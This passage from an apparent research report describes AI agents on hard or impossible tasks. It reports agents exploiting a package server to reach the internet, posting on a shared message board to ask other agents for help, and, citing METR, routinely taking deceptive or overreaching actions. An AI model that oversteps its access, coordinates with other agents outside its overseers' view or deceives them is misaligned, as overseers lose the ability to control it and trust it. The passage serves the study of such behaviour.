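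Longer runs could raise the rate again. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. A forecast based on today's products may be too low once customers can run agents for days.

Difficult tasks are probably the best warning sign. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. This pattern may not be peculiar to ExploitGym, because OpenAI also found two similar cases from May, in training exercises that had nothing to do with breaking into software. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet from links that it couldn't open, and tried to exploit the package server to reach the internet.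 Another needed a protein database file that it couldn't get, and left a note on the server asking other agents for it.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the same pattern across several companies, whose agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions when they faced hard tasks. METR could notice this without explaining each incident. A company can use the pattern to predict where trouble is likely, then test the prediction by giving a new model many kinds of impossible tasks and counting how often it stops and reports the problem. OpenAI says it is now expanding training that rewards models for stopping and reporting the problem. If a model trained this way still looks for ways around the rules on new kinds of tasks, the company will have learned that its repair works only on the kinds used in training.
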